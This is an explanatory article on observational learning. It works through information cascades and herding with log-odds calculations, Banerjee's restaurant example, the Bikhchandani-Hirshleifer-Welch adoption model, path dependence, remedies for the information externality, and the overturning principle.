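# Herding and information cascades: how much weight to give earlier choices when their order is known

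## What can you learn from watching others choose one after another?

People often face the same decision in turn, and those who choose later can see what earlier people chose. Shoppers notice which product sells, and investors notice which share offering fills up. Economists call the study of such situations observational learning or social learning. The field's best-known result, from 1992, is that people choosing in turn can all reason correctly from what they see and still settle on the worse option, even when their combined information would easily have identified the better one. This outcome is usually called herding or an information cascade.

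Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives the example of two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. A hundred people arrive one at a time. From general knowledge, they all put the chance that A is better at 51 percent. Each also has a private tip, which may be wrong, and all the tips are equally reliable. Suppose 99 of the tips favour B, but the one person with a tip for A arrives first and goes to A. The second diner infers the first diner's tip from this choice and weighs it against her own tip for B. The two tips cancel, so the slight general lean towards A decides the matter and she goes to A too. She would also have chosen A if her tip had favoured A, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. The same holds for every later diner. All hundred eat at A, although anyone who could see all the tips would be practically certain that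 B is better.

### Evidence in odds and log-odds

The state is the unknown fact that determines which option is right, in this example which restaurant is better. A private signal is imperfect evidence about the state that only one person sees, such as a tip one diner has heard. Its precision is the probability that it points to the true state. Others see only the choice that person makes. The public belief is the probability an observer would assign to each state after seeing the earlier choices but no private signal.

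Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of A are the probability that A is better divided by the probability that B is better. The odds after a signal equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the signal's probability if A is better to its probability if B is better. *Notes on Information and Coordination* (Chamley, 2020) also gives the rule in logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition. The natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, is zero when A and B are equally likely to be better, positive when A is more likely to be better, and negative when B is.

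A tip for A with a precision of 0.7 multiplies the odds of A by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, and so adds ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847 to the log-odds. This takes someone who began with log-odds of zero to a probability of 70 percent. A second, independent tip for A brings the total to 1.695, or 84 percent, and a third brings it to 2.542, or 93 percent. A tip for B subtracts 0.847. Anyone who sees the tips directly can add them in any order and get the same total.

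Banerjee didn't specify how accurate the tips are, so suppose each is right with probability 0.7. The general lean towards A gives starting log-odds of ln(51/49), or 0.040. The first diner's choice of A raises the public log-odds to 0.887. The second diner's tip favours B, so she subtracts 0.847, is left with 0.040, and goes to A. Someone who had read all hundred tips would have log-odds of about −83, or odds of roughly 10^36 to 1 that B is better.

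### What a choice leaves out

Two things make a choice a poorer source than the signal behind it. One is coarseness. A diner with a faint leaning towards A and a diner with excellent information about A walk through the same door, and an observer cannot tell them apart. The other is that a choice also reflects what the chooser saw other people do. To judge it, an observer has to ask how probable that choice was in each state, given everything that the chooser had already seen. The weight of a choice is the amount by which seeing it shifts the public log-odds:

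weight = ln [ probability of this choice if A is better / probability of this choice if B is better ], with both probabilities taken given the earlier choices.

The first diner's choice has a weight of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847, the full value of her tip. The second diner, having seen the first go to A, is certain to go to A whichever restaurant is better, so her choice has a weight of ln(1/1) = 0. If the first diner had gone to B instead, the public log-odds would be −0.807 and the second diner would follow her own tip whichever restaurant it favored, so her choice would have the full weight of 0.847. The second diner's place in line and the quality of her tip are the same in both cases, so the difference in weight comes entirely from the first diner's choice.

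This is why the order of choices matters so much, even though the order of signals does not matter at all. If the lone diner with a tip for A arrives second, she eats at A, but the next two people go to B on their own tips and everyone else follows them. If she arrives third or later, the first two diners have already gone to B and the public log-odds have reached −1.65, so she eats at B despite her own tip. In every order except the one in Banerjee's story, then, at least 99 of the same hundred people eat at B.

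Chamley gives the example of a taxi that hits a pedestrian at night and drives off, in a town where 90 percent of taxis are yellow and the rest are red. Witnesses identify the colour correctly four times out of five. A visitor who knows nothing about the local taxis thinks he saw red and says so. His report multiplies the odds of red by four, from 1/9 to 4/9, which is a probability of 31 percent. A resident who thinks he saw red, and who tries to name the likeliest colour, will report yellow because it is still more probable. He would also have reported yellow if he thought he saw yellow, so his report is sensible but carries no information about the taxi's colour. A second resident who reasons the same way adds nothing. But if the visitor speaks first, a resident who also thinks he saw red will find red more likely, at 64 percent, and report it.

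The second diner in the restaurant line also chooses reasonably, since A is the better bet given what she knows, but the people behind her lose out. If she had always followed her own tip, the third diner would have learned that it favored B and gone there, and everyone else would have followed. Banerjee called this harm to later people the herd externality, and he showed that a group might agree in advance to stop its first few members from watching one another.

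### Cascades and herds

The second diner is in an information cascade because her best choice is the same whatever her private signal is, so later observers learn nothing from her choice. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) explained why a cascade lasts in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. If one person's choice adds nothing to the public belief, the next person starts from the same belief with a signal of the same quality, and so must ignore that signal too. The cascade continues until something from outside disturbs it, such as new public information or a better-informed person.

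A herd is a run in which everyone from some point on makes the same choice. Herds and cascades often occur together, and writers often use the two words interchangeably. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), distinguishes them. A herd is defined by what people did, while a cascade depends on what a person would have done under every signal she might have received.

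Suppose that tips vary in strength and that, very rarely, someone gets one strong enough to outweigh any run of earlier choices. No diner is then ever in a cascade, because a strong enough tip for B would have led any of them to choose B. Still, there may come a point after which nobody gets such a tip, and everyone chooses A from then on. Smith and Sørensen (1996) write in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, "Cascades might never arise, even though herds must." A cascade can also occur without a herd, when one person ignores her tip but the next, who has better information, does not ignore his.

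In a cascade, each further choice gives an observer no information, but in a herd without a cascade it still gives a little, because the person could have broken away and did not. Choices alone do not show whether a herd is a cascade, so Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, had to elicit their subjects' beliefs as well as record their choices. Researchers also use the terms loosely. Banerjee's "herd behavior" is essentially a cascade, while Chen (2026), in *Herding with Multiple States*, uses "herding" for any case in which the public belief settles where the best available choice may still be wrong.

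### The standard assumptions

Much of the later theory comes from dropping the assumptions of the basic 1992 model one at a time. The model assumes that people decide in a fixed order that everybody knows, and that each person sees every earlier choice. Everyone has the same tastes, so the best option for one is the best for all. Nobody's payoff depends on what other people choose. The signals are conditionally independent, meaning that if you knew the state, one person's signal would tell you nothing about another's. Finally, everyone follows Bayes' rule and knows that everyone else does.

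If people can choose when to act, waiting is also informative. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes a 1997 model by Zhang in which everyone waits until the person with the most precise signal acts. The others then immediately copy that person, so the whole population acts on a single signal.

A partial view of the past makes it harder to work out what each predecessor knew. *Informative Imitation* (2026) models people who see only a few earlier choices and cannot tell how long a herd has lasted. In this model, a herd can become more informative when uninformed people are more willing to join it, contrary to the lesson of the restaurant example. In *Sequential Social Learning from Outcomes*, Danenberg and Wolitzky (2026) model people who see signals of how earlier choices turned out, but not the choices themselves. Learning succeeds in their model when private signals are very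 noisy and fails when they are very accurate, because accurate private signals make other people's actions harder to guess, and an outcome is hard to interpret without knowing the action that led to it.

When tastes differ, an unusual choice may reflect unusual taste rather than good information. Smith and Sørensen (2000) found that beliefs can then settle at a point where past choices offer no decisive lesson to anyone, and each type of person stays divided between two actions forever. Payoffs can also depend on what others choose. A full restaurant means a long wait, so a diner may go elsewhere even while believing that the crowd chose the better restaurant.

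In *Social Learning with Correlated Information*, Awaya and Krishna (2026) find that almost all of this work assumes private signals are conditionally independent. They doubt that this holds in financial markets, where advisers and newsletters all draw on the same central-bank announcements and rumours. When signals resemble one another, people need to see a longer run of identical choices before they are justified in ignoring their own signal. The assumption of shared rationality fails when people forget that their predecessors were also copying, and so count one tip many times.

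The example is also simplified in having only two states. Chen showed that with three or more, people's starting belief can determine whether a line of deciders learns the right action or herds on a wrong one. The starting belief doesn't affect this when there are two states and finitely many actions, as long as people start by giving both states some chance.

### Where the idea came from

Three papers introduced the theory in 1992. Banerjee's appeared in August. He credited the restaurant story to an anonymous referee. His formal model is rather different, with people looking for the one good asset among a continuum of them and only some people having a signal. The paper by Bikhchandani and colleagues followed in October and introduced the term "informational cascade". In one of their examples, a referee who hears that another journal has rejected a manuscript has reason to lean towards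 rejecting it, and a third referee who knows of two rejections has more reason to do so. Welch (1992), in *Sequential Sales, Learning, and Cascades*, applied the reasoning to companies that sell shares to the public for the first time. If investors decide in sequence, later ones may rationally ignore their own information and imitate the early ones, and Welch's model predicts that offerings succeed or fail quickly.

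Sociologists and anthropologists had been modelling social influence for decades before 1992, mostly by assuming that people adjust their opinions or habits by a mechanical rule. In the models from the 1992 papers, people make the best use of everything they see, but they can still all make the same choice, even a wrong one.

### Other reasons for doing what others do

Identical choices in a row don't by themselves show that people learned from one another. In 1992 Bikhchandani and colleagues listed the existing explanations for such uniformity: penalties for people who deviate, benefits from matching others, a preference for conformity, and direct communication about which option is better. Driving on the right where everyone else does is an example of matching, and it benefits drivers whether or not they think the right is the better side. Devenow and Welch (1996) describe a further motive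 among managers, who may "hide in the herd" so that nobody can assess them individually. None of these explanations applies to the restaurant line, where diners neither mind eating alone nor gain from company. Each follows only because the earlier choices provide evidence.

The explanations predict different responses to news. Penalties and matching benefits tend to make a practice sturdier the longer it lasts, but a cascade does not strengthen with age. The public log-odds are 0.887 after the first diner and still 0.887 after the hundredth. If a newspaper then prints a review in favour of B that is no more reliable than one diner's tip, the figure drops to 0.040, and the next person with a tip for B goes to B. Bikhchandani and colleagues considered this fragility the main thing their theory explained that the others did not, since mass behaviour does sometimes change in response to small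 events.

Banerjee saw no contradiction between his account and those based on matching or reputation, and according to the 2021 survey, most applications probably involve several of these motives together. A choice that somebody made to match others or to avoid blame is weak evidence about the state, so an observer who takes it for a judgement of quality will overrate it.

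## How can a few early choices decide what everyone else does?

In the restaurant line, a slight general lean towards A settled every tie. The model that Bikhchandani and colleagues worked through in 1992, which became the field's standard example, has no such lean. A new product is equally likely to be good or bad. People decide in turn whether to adopt or reject it, and adopting is right only if the product is good. Each person sees all the earlier choices and has a private signal, favourable or unfavourable, which is correct with probability p, called its precision. Anyone who thinks the product is equally likely to be good or bad tosses a coin. In this example, p is 0.7.

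### The first four deciders

The first person has only her own signal, so she follows it. Her adoption has a weight of 0.847, like the first diner's choice.

Suppose she adopts. If the second person has a favourable signal, he adopts too. If his signal is unfavourable, it exactly cancels what he inferred from her choice, and he tosses the coin. He therefore adopts with probability 0.7 + 0.3/2 = 0.85 if the product is good, and 0.3 + 0.7/2 = 0.65 if it is bad. The weight of his adoption is ln(0.85/0.65) = 0.268, less than a third of hers. His adoption carries so little weight because about 27 percent of second adopters in this position had an unfavourable signal and adopted after the coin toss.

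If he rejects instead, his signal must have been unfavourable. His choice therefore has the full weight of 0.847 in the opposite direction, which returns the public log-odds to zero.

After two people adopt, the public log-odds are 1.116. A third person with an unfavourable signal subtracts 0.847, which leaves 0.268, so she still adopts. She would also have adopted on a favourable signal, so she is in a cascade and her choice should get no weight as evidence. The fourth person therefore starts from the same 1.116 and also adopts whatever her signal.

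| Choice | Probability if good | Probability if bad | Weight | Public log-odds afterwards | Public belief that the product is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First adopts | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.847 | 0.847 | 70% |
| Second adopts | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.268 | 1.116 | 75.3% |
| Third adopts | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.116 | 75.3% |
| Fourth adopts | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.116 | 75.3% |
| Second rejects after first adopts | 0.15 | 0.35 | −0.847 | 0 | 50% |

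When the first two people disagree, the third is in the same position as the first, so her choice again has full weight. The fourth is then in the second person's position, and his choice has a weight of 0.268 if he agrees with the third and 0.847 if he disagrees.

### What people do when they are torn

The second adoption has a weight of 0.268 if a tied person flips a coin. If she follows her own signal instead, the second choice always reveals the second signal, and a second adoption has a weight of 0.847. Two adoptions then bring the public log-odds to 1.695, a probability of 84 percent. The third person still ignores her own signal, but the two signals she relies on were both favourable. If a tied person copies whoever went before, the second adoption has no weight and the cascade starts one place earlier, as it did in the restaurant line because of the lean towards A.

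Writers on the subject tend to pick whichever tie-breaking rule is convenient. In the 2021 version of the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, tied people flip a coin, and in a later version they follow their own signals. Exact ties would disappear if people's signals differed even slightly in precision. A second person with a more precise signal than the first would follow it, and one with a less precise signal would copy the first person's choice. An observer weighing the second of two matching choices therefore needs some idea of what people do when they are nearly indifferent. Depending on what they do, the second choice can deserve anywhere from no weight to the full weight of a signal.

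### A lead of two

Opposite choices cancel, so each person needs to know only how far adoptions are ahead of rejections, or the reverse. With no lead, she follows her signal. With a lead of one, she joins the majority if her signal agrees with it and tosses the coin if it does not. With a lead of two, she joins the majority whatever her signal. (When signals come in more than two strengths, two matching choices may not be enough.)

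A line avoids a cascade only if the first and second people disagree, then the third and fourth, and so on. Each pair disagrees with probability p(1 − p), where p is the precision of each person's signal. At a precision of 0.7, this probability is 0.21, so 79 percent of lines are in a cascade after two people and 96 percent after four. Only about one line in 2,500 reaches more than ten people without a cascade. Less precise signals barely delay cascades. Even when signals are almost worthless, a pair disagrees only a quarter of the time, and fewer than one line in a thousand gets past ten people without a cascade.

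The same pairs give the chance that the cascade is the right one. Suppose the product is good. Both members of a pair adopt with probability p(1 + p)/2, or 0.595. Both reject with probability (1 − p)(2 − p)/2, or 0.195. Otherwise they cancel out and the next pair starts afresh, so only the first two probabilities matter:

chance of a correct cascade = 0.595 / (0.595 + 0.195) = 0.753

or, for any precision, p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)).

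Someone who sees no earlier choices is right 70 percent of the time, and someone who sees a thousand is right 75.3 percent of the time. The second person gains nothing from seeing the first person's choice, because it can change his mind only when the evidence is tied, and then either option is equally likely to be right. The third person is right 74.2 percent of the time, so he already gets most of the benefit that anyone will get.

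If people facing a tie follow their own signals, the chance of a correct cascade is noticeably higher, at p²/(p² + (1 − p)²). Cascades also start a little later under this rule, because the first two people agree only 58 percent of the time when p = 0.7.

| Precision of each signal | Right when deciding alone | Correct cascade, coin at ties | Correct cascade, own signal at ties |
|---|---|---|---|
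| 0.55 | 55% | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| 0.60 | 60% | 63.2% | 69.2% |
| 0.70 | 70% | 75.3% | 84.5% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 85.7% | 94.1% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 94.0% | 98.8% |

If everyone could see the earlier signals as well as the choices, the third person would have three signals and would be right 78.4 percent of the time, already better than anyone manages in the original line. The eleventh person would be right 92.2 percent of the time and the twenty-first 97.4 percent, and accuracy would keep rising towards 100 percent. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that until a cascade starts, people behave the same way whether signals are public or private. After that, a long enough run of contrary signals will change behaviour only if the signals are public.

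To measure the loss, the 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues calculates how much of the gap in accuracy between deciding alone and being certain people close by watching others. At a precision of 0.7, the share is (0.753 − 0.70)/0.30, or 18 percent, and they find that it is less than half at every precision. That finding assumes that people flip a coin when their evidence is tied. If they follow their own signals instead, the share is 48 percent at a precision of 0.7 and 71 percent at 0.8. Under either rule, accuracy stops rising after the first few people, however long the line.

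### The same signals in a different order

Suppose ten people are deciding about a good product, and seven have favourable signals while three have unfavourable ones. Someone who saw all ten signals would have log-odds of 4 × 0.847 = 3.389 and be 97 percent sure that the product was good.

All ten people adopt if the first two have favourable signals, and all ten reject if the first two have unfavourable signals, even though seven of the remaining eight then have favourable ones. When the ten signals arrive in random order, the chance that the line ends up rejecting is 22 percent if people with tied evidence flip a coin, and 8 percent if they follow their own signals. Economists call this path dependence, meaning that the outcome depends on the order in which the evidence arrived as well as on the evidence itself.

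Two towns with the same product and the same mix of opinions can therefore settle on opposite choices, so a difference between their choices is poor evidence that different things suit them. Banerjee suggested herding might help explain why fashions change unpredictably and why asset prices seem to move more than they should.

### How little news it takes to end a cascade

A cascade does not grow stronger as more people join it, as in the restaurant line. Here, the earlier choices outweigh a person's unfavourable signal by only 0.268, so she will reject the product if a newspaper prints a report against it with a weight of more than 0.268. Such a report needs a precision of only about 57 percent, far below the 70 percent of a private signal. If tied people follow their own signals, the earlier choices are stronger evidence and the report needs a precision of 70 percent.

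The report ends the cascade but does not necessarily reverse it. If its precision is 0.7, the public log-odds fall to 0.268, so the next person adopts on a favourable signal and rejects on an unfavourable one. Her choice again has the full weight of 0.847, like the first person's. Later people may return to adopting or switch to rejecting, but either way the choices now reflect private signals, which the cascade had kept out.

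Occasional public reports help people in the long run. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated their effect when each private signal is right with probability 0.75 and there is a small chance, before each decision, of a public report as reliable as one private signal. With no reports, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade with probability 0.81. That probability rises to 0.86 with an average of one report per thousand people, and to 0.98 with an average of ten.

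Public news can do harm if it arrives before anyone has chosen. Suppose a report with a precision of 0.71 appears first. It slightly outweighs every private signal, so everyone follows it and is right 71 percent of the time. The first two people become more accurate by one percentage point, but the third becomes less accurate by three points, and those much further back by more than four, because they would have been right 75.3 percent of the time without the report. A first decider who is slightly better informed than the rest has the same effect on those behind her. But once a cascade has begun, public news can only help those still to choose, because the choices they see had already stopped adding information.

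Even the suspicion that circumstances have changed can reverse a cascade. In another example from the 1992 paper, each private signal is right with probability 0.9, and after the hundredth person there is a 10 percent chance that the state is drawn afresh. A fresh draw often gives the same state as before, so the chance that the right choice changes is only 5 percent. But the possibility of a change weakens the public belief so much that the next person rejects if her signal is unfavourable, even after a long run of adoptions. If the person after her also has an unfavourable signal, a cascade of rejections starts. The chance of a reversal is at least 9.35 percent, nearly twice the chance that the right choice has changed. If all signals were public, behaviour would change about 5 percent of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues offered such reversals as an explanation of fads.

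### What each follower costs the people behind

The herd externality from the restaurant example is usually called the information externality, and this model shows how large it can be. A tied second person loses nothing by following his own signal, because both options look equally good to him. Yet if all tied people did so, the chance of a correct cascade would rise from 75.3 to 84.5 percent.

People already in a cascade can give those behind them new information by following their own signals, but they will then be right less often. For example, a third person who sees two adoptions and has an unfavourable signal will be right 57 percent of the time if she adopts and 43 percent if she rejects.

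As a remedy, Banerjee proposed keeping the first few people from seeing one another's choices. If the first eleven people in a line of a thousand choose this way, each of them is right 70 percent of the time. Everyone after them can follow the majority of the eleven and be right at least 92.2 percent of the time. On average, at least 919 of the thousand choose correctly, compared with about 753 in the ordinary line. In *Optimizing Information in the Herd*, Sgroi (2000) studied a similar scheme, in which a planner or a firm makes some people decide early, and interpreted some promotional campaigns as attempts to do this.

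The independent choices can also be spread along the line. In *How fragile are information cascades?*, Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017) assumed that a few people always follow their own signals and that nobody else knows who they are. At our precision of 0.7, 70 percent of these people choose against a wrong cascade and only 30 percent against a correct one, so later people can eventually tell the two apart by counting the dissenters. Enough people must follow their own signals to reveal a mistake, but each of them has a 30 percent chance of choosing wrongly. The best compromise is for the person in place t to be one of them with a probability proportional to 1/t. Their formula puts this probability at about 24/t, so very early people all follow their own signals and hardly anyone far down the line does. The chance of a wrong choice then falls roughly as 7/t, whereas in the original model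 it stays at about a quarter.

Paying people to dissent can also work. In *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning* (2026), a planner offers a subsidy for going against the herd, but only when the public belief is already extreme. People with strong contrary signals then act on them. Few people collect the subsidy, so the planner can keep his spending as low as he likes, but he must have an unlimited budget to back the offer.

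Herding is not always a mistake. Smith, Sørensen and Tian (2021), in *Informational Herding, Optimal Experimentation, and Contrarianism*, worked out how people should choose to maximise everyone's combined payoffs, with later payoffs discounted. They found that people should herd less readily than they do when each maximises only her own payoff, but that at some public beliefs they should still ignore their own signals.

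### Banerjee's line of a continuum of options

Herds can form even when a choice can convey more than a yes or a no, as in Banerjee's model, which has infinitely many options. The options are assets, one for each point on a line from 0 to 1. Exactly one pays, and nobody starts with any idea which. Each person has a signal with probability a. The signal points to one asset and is right with probability b. When it is wrong, it points to an asset at random, so two wrong signals practically never point to the same one.

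The first person follows her signal if she has one. If she has none, she picks the asset at 0, so later people can tell that she had no signal. The second person copies the first if he has no signal. If he has one, he must choose between two equally good signals, and Banerjee assumes that he follows his own.

Suppose the first two people have both chosen the same asset, other than 0, and the third has a signal for a different one. The first person must have had a signal, and it was as good as the third person's. The second person either had no signal and copied the first, or had a signal for the same asset, which could happen only if that asset was the right one. His choice is therefore weak evidence for the asset, much like the second adoption in the simpler model. It makes the odds of their asset against the third person's 1 + ab/(1 − a) to 1, which is 1.7 to 1 if half of all people have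 signals and 70 percent of signals are right. The third person therefore abandons her signal and follows them. Everyone after her does the same, except anyone whose signal matches an asset that somebody has already chosen, because a match proves that the asset is the right one.

Herds can form later as well. If the first few people all have different signals, the next person without one copies somebody, and a crowd forms there. The right asset is never found if everyone up to that point was wrong. In an endless line, this happens with probability

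(1 − a)(1 − b) / (1 − a(1 − b)),

which is 18 percent with the same numbers, and 82 percent if only one signal in ten is right. If people chose without seeing one another, someone in a large enough population would be sure to find it.

The herd survives because an asset close to the right one earns nothing, so the third person gains nothing by shifting her choice slightly towards her own signal. She either follows the crowd exactly or ignores it. Banerjee contrasts this with a model in which people take turns guessing an unknown average and lose more the further off they are. Each guess then moves slightly with the guesser's signal, so later people can work out that signal, and the guesses converge on the truth. Investors might reveal their signals in the same way if they could vary how much money they put into an asset, though some purchases, such as machines, come in only a few sizes.

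He also considered a larger prize for the first person to find the right asset, as there often is in academic research. This makes people follow their own signals for longer, but they still join the crowd once enough others have chosen the same asset.

Adding options can even make early choices less informative. In an example from the 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, the truth is either 0 or 1, and people are scored by the squared distance between their choice and the truth. If 0 and 1 are the only options and each person's signal is right with probability 0.7, the first person's choice reveals her signal. If 0.5 is also an option, she chooses it whichever signal she has, because her belief that the truth is 1 is either 0.7 or 0.3, and both are closer to 0.5 than to 0 or 1. Her choice no longer reveals her signal, so it deserves no weight, and everyone after her also chooses 0.5.

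## Which of the earlier choices should count most?

In the two-signal model, two matching choices at the start determine all the later ones, so an observer can ignore those. This is partly because every signal in that model has the same strength. In practice, one diner may have heard a vague rumour about a restaurant while another has a friend in its kitchen. If a signal can occasionally be strong enough to outweigh all the earlier choices, every choice deserves some weight, and observers have to work out how much.

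### Keeping a running total

Call the two states H and L, equally likely at first, and give the options the same names, so that choosing H is right in state H. Each person adds the log-odds of her own signal to the public log-odds and chooses H if the total is above zero. Suppose the public log-odds are 2. If she chooses H, observers learn that her signal's log-odds were above −2, and if she chooses L, they learn that it was below −2. They learn nothing else about her signal. The weight of her choice depends on how often signals fall on that side of the cutoff in each state:

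new public log-odds = old public log-odds + ln [ chance of this choice in state H / chance of this choice in state L ]

Both chances depend on the old public log-odds, which determine the cutoff. Smith and Sørensen built their general analysis on this rule, which works for any distribution of conditionally independent signals.

An observer who keeps this total needs no other record of the past. Two lines of people with different histories but the same public log-odds will behave the same way from then on. The observer must still take the choices in order, because the weight of each one depends on the total just before it.

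### Signals of every strength

In a simple example from Smith and Sørensen, each person's signal is a number s between 0 and 1, with density 2s in state H and 2 − 2s in state L, so high signals are more common in H and low ones in L. By Bayes' rule, someone who has only the signal s believes H with probability s. A signal of 0.6 is weak evidence for H, and a signal of 0.99 is nearly conclusive. Exact ties almost never happen, so how people break them no longer matters.

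Let R be the public odds of H. A person's own signal multiplies these odds by s/(1 − s), so she chooses H if s is above the cutoff t = 1/(1 + R). The chance of a signal below t is t² in state H and 2t − t² in state L. The effect of each choice follows:

- A choice of H multiplies the odds by (1 − t²)/(1 − t)² = (1 + t)/(1 − t) = (R + 2)/R, so the new odds are R + 2.
- A choice of L multiplies the odds by t²/(2t − t²) = t/(2 − t) = 1/(1 + 2R), so the new odds are R/(1 + 2R).

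The second rule is the first rule applied to the odds of L, which are 1/R. A choice of L raises these odds to 1/R + 2. Each choice therefore adds two to the odds of the state it favours.

Suppose ten people in a row choose H and the eleventh chooses L.

| Choice | Chance in state H | Chance in state L | Weight | Public odds of H afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First chooses H | 0.750 | 0.250 | 1.10 | 3 |
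| Second chooses H | 0.938 | 0.563 | 0.51 | 5 |
| Third chooses H | 0.972 | 0.694 | 0.34 | 7 |
| Tenth chooses H | 0.998 | 0.903 | 0.10 | 21 |
| Eleventh chooses L | 0.002 | 0.089 | −3.76 | 0.49 |

The first choice has eleven times the weight of the tenth, although both people had equally good information. The eleventh choice outweighs the other ten put together.

### Why agreement adds less and less

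After nine people have chosen H, the tenth would also choose it 99.8 percent of the time if H were true and 90 percent of the time if it were false, so her choice is only weak evidence that H is true.

Once the public log-odds are high, the weight of one more matching choice is about equal to the probability that the person would have broken away if the crowd were wrong (Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz, 2017, *The Speed of Sequential Asymptotic Learning*). In the example, an eleventh person would break away from a mistaken crowd with probability 0.089, and the weight of her choosing H is 0.091.

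An observer therefore learns little from agreement where strong signals are rare. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2023), in *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning*, worked out how quickly the public odds grow during a long run of identical choices. In this example, the chance that a signal leaves its holder less than q sure of H shrinks in proportion to q as q gets small, so doubling the odds takes a run about twice as long. If that chance shrank in proportion to q², doubling the odds would take about four times as long a run.

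### The overturning principle

The eleventh person saw ten people choose H and knew that this made the odds 21 to 1 in favor of H. She chose L anyway, so her signal must have been below 1/22, which on its own would make anyone at least 95 percent sure of L. Observers do not see her signal, but they can infer from her choice that it was at least this strong.

Her choice lowers the public odds in favour of H from 21 to 0.49, so someone with no signal of his own should now side with her against the other ten. Economists call this the overturning principle. A single contrary choice tips the public evidence towards the option just chosen, however long the run before it. Sørensen introduced the principle in the 1990s, and Arieli and colleagues give a short proof. The last person to choose knew everything that a later observer knows, and also had her own signal. Since she chose L, she must have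 thought the probability of H was at most one half. The observer's belief is an average of the beliefs that could have led her to choose L. The probability of H is at most one half in each of those beliefs, so it is at most one half in their average.

The principle also applies when the stakes are unequal. In Smith and Sørensen's version of the example, people decide whether to make an investment that gains u in state H and loses 1 in state L. They decline only if the odds of L are above u. Each refusal adds 2u to the odds of L, so after any refusal those odds are more than twice what an observer needs to decline as well.

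How far the odds swing depends on how strong signals can be. Smith and Sørensen's encyclopedia article *Observational Learning* includes an example in which no signal can leave anyone more than two-thirds sure of either state. If gains and losses are equal, ten choices of H bring the public odds to just under 2, and a choice of L then brings them back to almost exactly 1. The lone dissenter cancels the ten earlier choices but does not outweigh them. Similarly, in the two-signal model, a rejection after one adoption returned the public log-odds to zero.

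### The same totals in a different order

If the lone L comes first instead of last, the odds drop from 1 to 1/3, and the ten choices of H then raise them to 20.3. Ten people chose H and one chose L in both cases, but an observer with no signal should choose H with 95 percent confidence if the L came first and L with 67 percent confidence if it came last.

| Place of the single L among ten H | Public odds of H | Public belief in H |
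|---|---|---|
| First | 20.3 | 95% |
| Sixth | 10.5 | 91% |
| Ninth | 4.5 | 82% |
| Tenth | 2.5 | 71% |
| Eleventh | 0.49 | 33% |

If the L comes tenth, the next person chooses H, which puts H back in the lead. But the odds in favor of H are then only 2.5 to 1, lower than the 3 to 1 that a single H would give at the start of the line. The nine H choices before the L have almost no influence left.

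In this example, when the line switches from L to H, the odds of H just before the switch are below 1, and the switch raises them to between 2 and 3. Every further H adds two. After a run of k identical choices, the odds in favour of the latest choice are therefore between 2k and 2k + 1, and whatever happened before the run can change them by at most 1. An observer who knows the length of the latest run can practically ignore everything before it, including how many people chose each option.

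The next person also has a signal, so she will not always choose what the public evidence favours. After ten H and one L, she chooses H only if her signal alone would make her more than 67 percent sure of H. She follows the dissenter about 75 percent of the time overall, with a rate of 89 percent if the dissenter was right and 45 percent if the crowd was right.

### Mann's prediction about the last chooser

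The example has only two states, and one option is always right. *Collective decision making by rational individuals* (Mann, 2018) studies a case in which one option can be slightly or much better than the other. The model is meant for people and also for animals, such as fish that swim one after another into either arm of a Y-shaped maze. Let x be the value of option A minus the value of option B. Before anyone chooses, x has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each individual makes a private estimate of x, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation ν.

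The first individual chooses A if its estimate is positive. Suppose it does. The second can tell that the first estimate was positive, but not how large it was. It will choose A unless its own estimate falls below some threshold Δ₂*, at which it expects the two options to be equally good. The threshold is the solution of

∫ x · φ((Δ₂* − x)/ν) · Φ(x/ν) · φ(x) dx = 0,

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For each possible x, the three factors after x are how well it fits the second individual's own estimate, how likely the first would have been to choose A, and how plausible x was at the start.

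With ν = 1, the threshold is −0.84, so the second individual chooses B only if its own estimate puts B ahead by at least 0.84. If the options are equally good, it follows the first individual about 80 percent of the time. This figure hardly changes with ν, because more noise makes an individual's own estimate and the choices of others less reliable by about the same amount.

For later individuals, the equation has one more factor for each earlier choice, which is Φ((x − Δⱼ*)/ν) if individual j chose A and Φ(−(x − Δⱼ*)/ν) if j chose B. Each threshold depends on the choices before it, so the thresholds have to be calculated in order, starting with the first individual.

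Mann then considered a series of individuals that all chose B, followed by one that chose A. A larger majority for B makes the next individual somewhat less likely to choose A, but in his calculations the probability always stays above one half, because of the overturning principle. The last chooser must have had private evidence that outweighed the whole majority, and an identical individual would have made the same choice with the same evidence, so the public information favours A. When the options are truly equal, the next individual's own estimate is equally likely to favour either, so that individual chooses A more often than not.

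That last step holds only if the options are equal, as they are in a maze with identical arms. If B is really better, the next individual will tend to favour B on its own estimate and may well follow the majority. Mann knew of no experiment that had tested the prediction directly. He suggested testing it with artificial companions, arranged so that the latest visible choice goes against an earlier majority.

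### When the dissenter made a mistake

*Observational Learning* questions whether one person who breaks away from a herd of a million would change what everyone else does, as the overturning principle implies. The principle relies on everyone being rational and knowing that everyone else is. Someone who goes against a herd may have had a strong signal, but she may also have made a mistake or wanted something different.

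Even very rare mistakes make a large difference. Suppose that after ten choices of H, the eleventh person has a 1 percent chance of choosing L by accident, whatever her signal is. If H is true, she has only a 0.2 percent chance of choosing L deliberately, so an accident is a much more likely explanation. Her choice of L now leaves the odds at 2.6 to 1 in favour of H, so observers should stay with the majority.

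In the example, the principle works only if mistakes are rare enough. If the public odds are R just before the contrary choice, that choice outweighs the earlier ones only if the chance of a mistake is below 1/R². This limit is one in 441 after ten choices of H, and about one in four million after a thousand. As the herd grows, a careful dissenter must have had a stronger signal, but any given dissenter is less likely to have been careful.

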